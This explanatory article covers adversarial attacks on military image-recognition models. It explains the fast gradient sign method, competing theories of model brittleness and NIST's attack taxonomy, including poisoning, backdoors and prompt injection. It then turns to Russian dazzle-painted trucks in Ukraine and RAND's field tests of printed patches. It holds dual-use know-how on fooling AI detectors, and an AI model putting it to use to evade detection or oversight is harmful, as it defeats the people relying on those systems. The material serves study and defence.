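# The deception of AI systems in defence, and the calls for robustness and explainability

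## How trained models reach decisions and how an opponent can change them

Armed forces use machine-learning systems to find vehicles, aircraft and people in pictures from drones and satellites, and more recently to summarise intelligence and suggest options to commanders. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. This suits jobs for which nobody can write good rules, such as telling a tank from a lorry in a grainy image. Using a model also gives an opponent something new to deceive. Many of the camouflage methods and decoys used against human observers work on models too, but a model can also fail on inputs that a person would easily interpret correctly.

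This tendency to fail sharply on inputs that differ, even slightly, from the training data is usually called brittleness. Defence ministries and researchers ask for two remedies, robustness and explainability. Robustness is the ability to keep performing when inputs are unfamiliar or chosen by an opponent. Explainability is the ability to give a person usable reasons for an output. How much either can help depends on what causes the failures, which in turn depends on how a model learns.

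### Learning from labelled images

A model receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel if the image is in colour. A classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each label in a fixed set, then outputs the label with the highest score. It computes the scores using weights, which are numbers that set how much each input counts towards the result. Nearly all modern image recognition uses neural networks, which often have many millions of weights arranged in layers, with each layer working on the output of the one before.

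Training sets the weights using a training set, a collection of images that people have labelled correctly. The training program takes a handful of images, computes the scores, and uses them to compute a loss, a single number that is high when the right label scored low. It then computes the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next handful, often for many thousands of rounds. Nobody gives the model a definition of a tank, so the weights come to reflect whatever in the pixels helps to lower the loss, whether that is the gun barrel or the churned mud that happens to surround the tanks in this collection.

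A detector finds objects in a scene and then labels them. People prepare its training images by drawing a box around each object and labelling it. During training, the loss penalises misplaced boxes as well as wrong labels. A typical detector outputs many candidate boxes, each with a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and the software discards every box below it. The detector can therefore miss an object altogether or draw a box around nothing. With a threshold of 0.5, an opponent can hide a vehicle by lowering the confidence of its box from 0.6 to 0.4, without making the vehicle look like something else.

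Developers check a trained model on a test set of labelled images that they kept out of training, because a model that had merely memorised its training images would do badly on new ones. But the test images usually come from the same pool as the training images, with the same cameras, places and season. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. Developers can then estimate its accuracy on further images from that pool at 95%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, but they can't conclude anything from this score about its accuracy on images from a different pool.

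A model's accuracy can drop even when new data differ only slightly from the data it was first tested on. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes an attempt to build new test sets for two standard image collections by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Models were significantly less accurate on the new sets, but their ranking hardly changed. The old scores were therefore useful for comparing models, but they overstated how well each would perform on new images, even in a controlled experiment where no one was trying to deceive the models.

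### Accidents and attacks

Researchers call an input out of distribution when it is unlike the data on which the model trained. Snow on the ground, a new camera or a new type of vehicle can produce such inputs by accident. The resulting errors may be frequent and serious, but no opponent chooses them. A tester can estimate how often the model fails in snow by testing it on pictures taken in snow.

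An opponent who searches for a way to make a network fail can succeed with much smaller changes than random noise would require. The best early demonstration is *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used a computer to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. They found one for every image they tried, usually too faint for a person to notice, and named the altered images adversarial examples, which became the field's main term. In tests on handwritten digits, the network was still right 51% of the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable. Searched changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to 0%.

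A model can therefore withstand a great deal of random disturbance and still have, very close to every ordinary input, another that makes it fail. Random sampling will almost never find these inputs. A standard test measures the average loss over the inputs that happen to arrive, but the relevant measure against an opponent is the worst loss over the inputs the opponent could produce, which can be high even when the average is low.

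### The worst input, worked out

Let x be an image with the correct label y, let L(x, y) be the model's loss on it, and let e be a limit on the size of any change to the image. Under the common definition, an adversarial example is x + d, where d is the change within that limit that maximises L(x + d, y), provided the model's answer is then wrong. Common measures of size include the largest change to any single pixel and the sum of the squared changes over all pixels. In practice, researchers also use the term for any small change that works, even if it is not the worst one. The limit is a proxy for the requirement that a person should still see the same thing. It suits a doctored image file fairly well but a vehicle with something painted on its roof rather badly, since paint alters a few pixels a great deal and leaves the rest unchanged.

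A model simple enough to check by hand shows why tiny changes to an image can matter. Its input is an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The model multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "tank" and a negative total means "no tank". The weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.01. The image contains a tank and scores +1, so the model classifies it correctly.

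The opponent may change each pixel by at most 0.02, about five steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. The opponent darkens pixels with positive weights by 0.02 and brightens those with negative weights by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by an average of only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. But together the 10,000 changes lower it by 2.0, from +1 to −1, and the model no longer detects the tank.

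If the same changes of 0.02 have random signs, most of them cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundred times less than when the opponent chooses the signs. This is why random noise has so little effect. If the image has only 100 pixels, with weights of the same size, the opponent can move the score by at most 0.02. For a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, the opponent's largest possible effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels.

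Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument in general form (the shift equals change per pixel × average weight × number of pixels) and turned it into an attack on real networks. A neural network is not one weighted sum. Over a short distance, though, its loss behaves almost like one, and the part of the weights falls to the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Training uses the gradient to ask how each weight should move to lower the loss on a fixed image. The attack holds the weights fixed and asks how each pixel should move to raise it. Then it throws away everything about the answer except the sign, and shifts every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

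d = e × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method takes a single gradient computation. It finds the worst change within the budget exactly for a plain weighted sum, and approximately, but usually well enough, for a network. A simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong under a budget of 0.25, at which people can still read the digits. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of such altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On a large photographic network, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the classification of a picture with a budget of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

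Having a person review the doubtful cases would not have caught these attacks because, judging by the confidence figure, they did not look doubtful.

### Why the weakness exists

An attack built on one model can also succeed against a different model, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split a collection of digit images into two halves and trained networks on each. They altered images to fool a network trained on one half. With the changes enlarged somewhat, these images also fooled a network trained only on the other half 43% of the time, while random noise of the same strength caused errors about 3% of the time. Their own guess about the nature of adversarial examples gives no reason to expect transfer. They suggested that these examples may be rare pockets scattered finely through the space of possible images, a little like the rational numbers among the reals, so that one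 lies near every image although chance never hits it.

The linear account explains why the same adversarial examples can fool different models. If the direction of a change to the input matters, rather than the exact point it reaches, adversarial examples fill broad regions. Models that learned the same task from similar data will also have similar weights, so changes in similar directions will fool them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by fooling a deep network and showing the same images to a simple linear classifier. Where both erred, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The researchers did not claim that linearity explains every shared mistake. They concluded that engineers choose near-linear components because they make networks easy to train, but that the same property makes the networks easy to mislead. Networks that respond only to inputs close to familiar examples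 had an average confidence of just 1.2% when fooled, but they generalised poorly.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute models' vulnerability to adversarial examples to the training data. Training rewards the use of any pattern that predicts the label. Some of these patterns are ones people use, such as ears or a tail. Others are too faint for people to notice, and although they do correlate with the label across the dataset, a small change to the pixels can reverse them. The paper calls these non-robust features. On this view, an attack alters evidence that the model is right to rely on, by the standards of its training, rather than exploiting a malfunction.

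In the experiment behind this, the researchers took training photographs from ten classes and altered each one slightly so that an existing network classified it as some other class. They then relabelled each photograph with that class, so a picture that was still plainly a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the labels looked wrong. They trained a new network on only these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. It scored 63.3% when they had picked the wrong classes at random and 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%. The lower score is more persuasive because, with random classes, a trace of the visible features may have helped a little. Under the fixed rule, the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, so whatever the network learned that carried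 over to real photographs must have come from patterns people do not see.

In the reverse experiment, they filtered a training set to keep only the features used by a network that already resisted attacks. A network trained on this set in the ordinary way was substantially resistant too. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that near-linear design alone explains the vulnerability, because the design had not changed. The two accounts are still compatible, since many faint but real patterns, added up almost linearly, would produce the arithmetic of the 10,000-pixel example. But they imply different remedies. A better kind of network might fix the problem if linearity is to blame, whereas if the data are to blame, any model that simply maximises accuracy will pick up the fragile patterns, and developers must actively prevent this. Ilyas and colleagues add that, as long as a model relies on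 patterns people cannot see, no explanation of its output can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to a person. They also allow that adversarial examples may have other causes.

Later work has proposed more explanations without settling on one. Several mathematicians had argued that adversarial examples are inevitable in spaces with very many dimensions (one per input number). Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, a study partly funded by the Italian defence company Leonardo. They trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions. The images violated the assumptions of the inevitability theorems, so the theorems do not apply to them, but attacks still became easier as resolution rose. For one type of network, the average squared change per pixel needed for attacks to succeed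 on nine images in ten fell about tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how many dimensions are spanned by the images a network confidently assigns to one label. For small colour pictures of 3,072 numbers each, the region for a single label spanned about 3,060 dimensions in a standard network, whereas real photographs of one class vary along only 10 or 20. If the "cat" region extends across almost the entire space, part of it lies close to any picture. Across 18 networks, smaller regions were correlated with greater resistance to adversarial examples, but the argument that region size causes the difference rests on a toy calculation. Even the most resistant networks had regions of around 250 dimensions, and the paper concludes that, after a decade of work, networks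 remain nowhere near as robust as human vision.

Another proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker slightly changes many overlapping features at once and the small spillovers add up on the target, as in the weighted sum but one level deeper in the network. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap generally meant more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could show only that this training reduced overlap, and only through an indirect measure. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*,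 likewise found in synthetic settings that overlap is enough to create the weakness, and they present this as a complement to the older explanations. A survey by Arora et al. (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, notes that their evidence from deep networks concerns interference at the output stage, not features recovered from intermediate layers. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links the reduced overlap to the data, explaining that training against attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features and so leaves fewer to represent.

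Researchers have not agreed on an explanation. Their disagreement matters less than it might to a military user, because none of these accounts gives a reason to expect that higher accuracy on ordinary test images will solve the problem.

### What an opponent can control and know

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard classification of attacks in its document AI 100-2. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen (training or deployment), by the attacker's goal, and by what the attacker controls and knows. It excludes accidental inaccuracy.

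Attacks on trained models have the same goals as traditional attacks on computer systems. An attack on integrity makes the system produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker. An attack on availability makes it slow or useless. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model, which in a military system could reveal what the owner's sensors have observed.

For predictive models such as classifiers and detectors, the NIST scheme lists six capabilities: control of training data, of the model, of the inputs at the time of use, of the labels, and of the source code, plus the ability to send queries and read the answers. Generative models, which write text or make images, get a scheme of their own. Put in terms of a battlefield, the points of entry look like this:

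| What the opponent controls | What the opponent does | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Covers, paints or adds objects before the camera takes its picture | Evasion |
| The sensor or its data link | Alters the signal or the image file on its way to the model | Evasion |
| Training data | Plants material so that the model learns something the attacker wants | Data poisoning |
| Training data and the scene | Teaches the model a hidden response, then displays the trigger | Backdoor |
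| The model or its code | Supplies altered weights or software libraries | Model poisoning, supply-chain attack |
| Queries | Sends inputs, reads the outputs and adjusts | Black-box evasion, theft of the model |
| Text | Hides instructions in a document that a language model will read as data | Indirect prompt injection |

NIST's category of input control covers both the scene and the sensor. An opponent inside the data link can set every pixel exactly, as in the experiments above, but one working in a field with a tarpaulin has to cope with distance, angle, shadow and dirt. Evasion is older than attacks on image models. By 2004, researchers had shown that spammers could get past a filter by adding innocent words to a message.

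Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send it queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the design but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and treat white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. An opponent with no access to the model can still use white-box methods by training a substitute on similar pictures, attacking that, and hoping the attack transfers to the original.

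Keeping a model secret therefore protects it less than it seems to, and a successful test does not prove that it is secure. Salvatore and colleagues note that a measured level of resistance is only an upper limit, because there may be a stronger attack that nobody has tried. Vassilev and colleagues describe most defences as empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work, without the kind of proof that backs modern cryptography. Training a model on attacks against itself is one of these empirical defences. Certified defences have a mathematical guarantee, but only for changes below a stated size.

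### Why war is a hard setting

Vassilev and colleagues observe that failures are more likely when systems meet novel or hostile inputs, and more serious when the stakes are high. Both conditions are present in war, where much of what civilian developers rely on to compensate is unavailable.

The most basic shortage is training data. An army can photograph its own tanks as easily as a company building a pedestrian detector can photograph pedestrians, but it may have only some parade photographs, a few blurred drone frames and simulated images of the enemy's newest tanks. Each of these sources differs from what the sensor will record over the front. Small datasets also give a model false clues. If every available picture of a certain launcher shows it in the same forest, the model can lower its training loss as much by recognising the forest as by recognising the launcher. Often nobody can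 inspect the object up close to check that its label is correct.

Opposing crews notice which of their vehicles draw fire, and this gives them a slow form of query access to the other side's detector. If a drone carrying its model on board comes down in enemy territory, the opponent may be able to examine the model directly, turning a black-box problem into a white-box one. Test scores become outdated as the opponent adapts. Retraining helps, but it needs labelled images of the new disguise, and these are scarce.

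Soldiers who rely on a detector can die if it misses a military vehicle, and civilians can die if it mistakes their car for one. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones. In a region with 50 military vehicles and 50,000 civilian ones, a detector that finds every military vehicle and wrongly flags only one civilian vehicle in a thousand will flag 100 vehicles, half of them civilian.

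## Disguises against target recognition in Ukraine

In the spring of 2026 Ukraine stepped up its drone attacks on trucks supplying Russian forces in occupied territory. The drones reached as far as 200 kilometres behind the front line and hit trucks on roads that civilians also use. One model used was the Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a polystyrene body and a reported price of $6,000. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, described how the Hornet reportedly attacks: software may flag an object in the camera picture, an operator selects it, and the drone then flies into it without further steering.

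A year earlier, Stepanenko (2025) explained in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that both armies wanted such software because a drone that recognises its own target needs less of an operator's attention and can get past the jamming of its radio link. The Hornet and its rivals only partly achieved this. According to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026), every drone in the war still needed at least one human operator in July, because drones used only elements of machine vision.

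### Striped trucks on the supply roads

On 30 May, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported on a Russian KamAZ truck painted in bold black and white stripes (Khomenko, *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*). The next day, a Russian news item, www1.ru's *“Zebra” vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), presented the pattern as a counter to the Hornet's optics. By 1 June, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) had shown several KamAZ and Ural trucks painted almost all over, including the wheels and tyres. Some had broad straight stripes and others a swirling, leaf-like design.

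RFE/RL treated the swirls as a possible next step after the stripes, which would suggest that Ukraine had already adapted and Russia had responded. The dates don't support this very well, because Newdick had pictures of both patterns two days after the first report of stripes. Russian units may have been trying different designs at the same time. Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative that develops military technology, told RFE/RL that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was "continuously adapting too". Its spokesman would not give specifics.

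The painters were probably guessing which patterns would work. In May, Defense Express reported that Russian forces had captured a Hornet drone and taken it apart, but Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* adds that they did not get the software that makes it work. Without the model, the Russians could not measure how a pattern changed its output. They could have trained a substitute and tested patterns on it, but there is no public sign that they did.

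### Why conspicuous paint can hide a truck

The idea dates from 1917, when the artist Norman Wilkinson devised bold geometric patterns, known as dazzle camouflage, for British ships. Submarine crews judged a ship's speed and heading from cues such as the height of its masts and the angle of its bow, as Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University explained in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report. The patterns left the ship visible but made crews misjudge its speed and heading, which spoiled the aim of their torpedoes.

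Defense Express correctly pointed out that recognition software makes no such estimates, but the stripes could still defeat it in another way. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with labels. For Russian vehicles, RFE/RL names forest green paint and the "Z" symbol of the invasion as obvious cues. Stripes cover the green and add strong edges that cut across the outline of the cab and body. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin used the field's term, saying that the paint pushes the vehicle out of distribution.

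If stripes painted on a truck lower the detector's confidence below the threshold, the operator gets no alert. Even someone who has never seen a striped truck knows that paint does not turn a truck into something else, but a model learns this only if its training images happen to show it.

Snow can have the same effect, but the Russian army chooses the paint and can change it. The army may be able to guess a pattern that works, without computing it against a model as *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) does.

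*Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) measured how well patterns on a car hid it from a detector in a driving simulator. The detector found a plain car at a rate of 0.91. Random patterns lowered the rate by as much as 0.34, and patterns that a program had searched for lowered it by as much as 0.52, so the best random pattern had about two-thirds of the best effect. Medium-sized blocks worked best, so a painter who picks the wrong stripe width may gain little. The experiment involved one simulated car and a detector that nobody had retrained. It makes the Russian idea plausible but doesn't show how well it would work against a Hornet over a real road.

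Newdick supposes the paint is meant more for the search phase, when software scans the ground for trucks, than for the final dive. He adds that it makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to look at the truck, even through a camera, since a person would spot a painted truck sooner than a plain one.

The type of camera also matters. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, said in the France 24 report that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, which pick up the heat of engines and bodies. If the thermal camera does most of the detecting, she expects the stripes to offer very little protection. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London was less certain, and wanted to know how the drones combine the two sensors and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

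### Tyres on bombers

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. Satellite images from August 2023 show Tu-95 bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid across their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were meant to keep missiles from recognising the bombers, though some observers took them for crude armour against drones. Ukraine had just begun to use a version of its Neptune missile that reportedly finds targets on land with an infrared imaging seeker, and it had received British and French cruise missiles with similar seekers.

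An image-matching seeker carries a library of reference pictures. As the missile approaches, the seeker compares its camera image with the library and steers towards a good enough match. This need not involve any training. Tyres placed on an aircraft's wings change their appearance and worsen the match, so the missile may not steer towards the aircraft. In principle, somebody can easily fix this by loading a reference picture of a bomber with tyres on it. A learned detector stores what it has learned about bombers across its weights rather than in pictures, so updating it takes many labelled examples and a new round of training. However, it may tolerate changes of angle and light that would make a direct comparison fail.

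Reports on the tyres tend to confuse their purpose with their effect. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, called tyres on wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that troubles "a lot of computer vision models". The War Zone took this as confirmation of its theory about missile seekers. But Moore was talking about models that users retrain on data they have labelled, and the quoted remarks include no count of missiles that missed. There are good arguments for the inferred purpose of the tyres, but their effect on any weapon is unknown.

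Russia also painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to produce the opposite error, a match where there is no aircraft.

### The retraining cycle

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, "after which the paint scheme could be changed and the cycle starts again". In each cycle, someone on the Ukrainian side has to notice the new pattern, which is hard because the software does not report the trucks it misses. People then collect and label pictures, developers retrain the model and check that it hasn't become worse at anything else, and units load the new version onto their drones.

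Moore complained that retraining takes too long. If it takes six months, she said, the opponent can put something other than tyres on the wings the day after the new model arrives and break it again. If retraining fully restores detection, each disguise works until the retrained model arrives, and detection then works until the opponent switches disguises. With Moore's illustrative figures of six months and one day, disguises would work over 99% of the time. If each side took a week, they would work 50% of the time. She proposed shortening the delay by letting the soldiers who first see a disguise label the pictures themselves and send them off for retraining.

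It is less clear that painting takes less labour than retraining. Suppose retraining takes 5,000 pictures and a person needs a minute to find and label each one. That is about 83 hours of work, and developers can then copy the new weights to every drone. Painting 1,000 trucks at five hours each takes 5,000 hours, and repainting them in a new pattern takes as long again. These figures are invented, but Russia does have to paint each truck, while Ukraine only has to retrain once for each pattern. Repainting a large fleet could easily take more labour than retraining. Russia's advantage is in time, and it can also save labour by painting only some trucks, each in a different way.

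Ukraine could respond by trying to prepare its models for patterns nobody has painted yet. Newdick notes that developers can train models quickly in a digital environment, where they could cover simulated trucks with any number of designs, though he considers it unclear how hard it would be to overcome endless variation. A model trained this way should learn to ignore paint and recognise trucks by shape. But civilians drive KamAZ trucks too, and paint is one of the cues that distinguish their trucks from the army's. De Cubber gave the example of a detector trained on military buses, which should not generalise to school buses.

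Newdick suggests that Ukraine could also train its drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) supports this idea, as it found that the large, opaque computed patches that hid vehicles best were so easy to detect themselves that they were worse camouflage overall. Marijan objects that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag whatever resembles it, such as the logo on a civilian vehicle. Civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones, so even rare mistakes of this kind would add up. For Ukraine, these mistakes may be a bigger problem than the labelling.

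### What anyone has measured

A test without an opponent showed how a change of view can affect a military recognition system. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program in remarks reported by Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program's data first came from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%.

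Simpson worried more about the confidence figure than the accuracy, with good reason. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would have done little to filter out errors made at 0.9. A disguised truck might also be labelled as something else with high confidence, rather than simply go undetected.

Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that this kind of brittleness occurs when too many training images come from one vantage point. The test can't show which change made the system perform worse, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. Simpson gave round figures in a talk and didn't give the number of images or define a correct answer. Air Force Times, retelling the story in 2026, said the 25% was "in real conditions", but Defense One describes an experiment.

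Neither army appears to have published a hit rate for the striped trucks, in June or since. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, promising on 3 June to hit "zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". Kolesnyk has an interest in saying so, but one of the Russian bloggers who reported the stripes also thought they were unlikely to affect modern algorithms. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, returned to the subject in July, but his argument still rested on the likely absence of striped trucks from training data.

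To measure whether the stripes work, one would need to compare how often the same software flags striped and plain trucks on the same roads. Videos of burning striped trucks would show only that the paint sometimes fails, because footage from a drone that flies past a truck without flagging it is unlikely to be posted. Ukraine has the recordings needed for the comparison, but if it published the result, Russia would learn which paint to use.

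Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gave a rough idea of how well the software worked before the stripes. He told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting caught less than half of targets, "because they are all still camouflaged". This is a manufacturer's estimate, not a test result. If it is roughly right, nets and branches were already defeating the software more often than not, and dazzle paint can add only a little to the problem.

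### Decoys, people and the operator's decision

People fall for deception too. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call near Pokrovsk in January 2025, pretending to be in a trench and asking for help. Russian soldiers were listening, and within two minutes two of them came out of a bunker to check, so the Ukrainians learned which side held the position. Maurin, who has since founded a company that makes decoys, proposes using such tricks against automated classifiers too, but says he has not observed their effect there. He expects a false signature to work best when it is new and to fail once developers have trained their classifiers on confirmed examples, much like the paint.

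There is even less evidence about dummy soldiers. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) raises the possibility that an AI system could mistake a mannequin for a soldier and waste ammunition on it. A human operator looking at a grainy picture could make the same mistake.

Human analysts also make mistakes, even on ordinary images. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon figures showing that analysts identified 84% of objects correctly, while Maven, the US military's targeting platform, identified about 60%, and under 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The figures don't measure how well either would identify disguised objects.

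Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a Ukrainian strike, although some experts believe that the Hornet could find and hit a target without human involvement. Matviyuk's company leaves the final decision to an operator in order to protect civilians. This helps with false alarms, because the operator can reject a flagged school bus. It does much less to prevent missed targets, which the paint is supposed to cause. If the software never flags a truck, nobody will consider striking it unless they happen to see it on the video.

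When each drone has its own operator, someone is usually watching, and the stripes may even help that person. But RFE/RL notes that the Hornet's software could let one person oversee several drones at once, and Meduza describes trained drone crews as scarce in armies already short of infantry. An operator with several screens has to rely on the alerts. If striped trucks don't trigger them, Ukraine can go back to having people search the roads by eye, but this would require the staff that the software was meant to save.

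## RAND's field test of printed patterns against aerial detection

The RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit research organisation, has tested printed patterns outdoors against aerial detectors. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. In their view, such attacks require too much knowledge and are too hard to carry out in the field, and older tricks are often cheaper and more effective.

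Zhang and colleagues imagined a near-future search in which the American side, Blue, uses cameras, radar images and intercepted communications to look for one valuable asset of the enemy, Red. Blue collects far more than its analysts can examine, so models go through the material and people check only what the models flag. Red wants the models to flag nothing. They ruled out tampering with the image files, because Red would first have to break into Blue's network, and from there it could do worse things. Red therefore has to change the object itself or the signal it sends.

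### What the attacker needs to know

The researchers first measured how much Red gains from knowing Blue's model. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as cars, ships and dogs. The network labelled 73% of test images correctly. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, giving Red different amounts of information. When Red did not have the model, it trained a substitute and relied on attacks built against the substitute also working on Blue's model.

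| What Red knows | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Complete secrecy raised Blue's accuracy by ten percentage points, but the model still performed close to the 10% expected from guessing. When the researchers blurred Red's training images to imitate a different sensor, Blue's accuracy rose only to 20%.

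These results fit poorly with the claim that high knowledge requirements protect military systems. One reason, Zhang and colleagues suggest, is that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that Red's substitute may have turned out very similar to Blue's model. An army that has to collect and label its own aerial or radar images might plausibly build a much worse substitute, but the experiment doesn't measure this. Red could also change every pixel in an image, which nobody can do by painting a real object.

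Both defences that RAND tried had drawbacks. Blue can split its training data among three models and switch to another if Red steals one. But each model then learns from less data, and accuracy under the black-box attack was 10–12% instead of 18%. Shuffling the pixels before they reach the model made attacks much less effective, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary images by 20%.

### A Jeep in the California desert

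A photographer flew a drone behind a Jeep Wrangler as it drove around a desert property. On some runs the researchers fixed adversarial patches to the Jeep or laid them along its route. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern computed to make a model err when it appears in view. The largest patches were four feet (1.2 metres) square. Three detectors of the same design processed the video. One was trained on satellite images, one on photographs taken from aircraft, and one on drone pictures of a Humvee, a US military vehicle.

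*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports scores as mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards boxes that are well placed and correctly labelled. When the researchers pasted the larger patches into test images by computer, the score fell from 0.45 to 0.00 for the aircraft model and from 0.71 to 0.02 for the Humvee model. Random patterns of the same size lowered the aircraft score only to 0.27 and left the Humvee score at 0.71, so the computed pattern caused most of the drop. The satellite model's fall from 0.05 to 0.02 means little because its score was already so low.

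The patches did almost nothing on the real Jeep. At about 100 feet they caused two of the models to detect the Jeep as two objects instead of one. Above that height even this effect disappeared, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Hartnett and colleagues judged the same test more harshly, saying they could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. They had expected the models to make a cluster of false detections on the patch and miss objects around it, not to detect one Jeep as two.

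Zhang and colleagues suspect that scale was the main problem. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 0.3 metres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents a pattern 48 metres across. The printed patch was 1.2 metres across, one-fortieth of that width. In a digital check, shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size undid the attack. Computing a patch over many random sizes can make it more robust to changes in size, but the researchers did this for only one patch, with sizes from half to double, far short of a factor of forty. The printing was probably not at fault, since close-up phone photographs of the patches produced false detections. The researchers thought Red might need patches the size of football fields at the distances from which armies watch each other.

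The patches were also unsuited to a test of hiding, because the attack maximises the detector's total loss, and a pattern can do that by producing false boxes while the detector still finds the real object. This happened with the Humvee images, where precision collapsed but mean average recall, which measures how many of the real objects the detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that hiding a Jeep by putting such a patch on it would make no practical sense. They put the patch on a Jeep so that they could film it against many backgrounds.

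### Other tests of printed patches

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) had already reported a more successful attack in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They used hundreds of photographs of the test sites, a street and a car park, to compute patches that would lower the detector's confidence that a car was present. They put prints about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of real cars and filmed them from heights of 40 and 60 metres (roughly 130 and 200 feet). Average confidence fell by between 25% and 80%, depending on the car and the light. With a detection threshold of 0.5, a car that scored 0.9 without a patch would still be detected after the smaller reduction, at 0.68, but not after the larger one, at 0.18.

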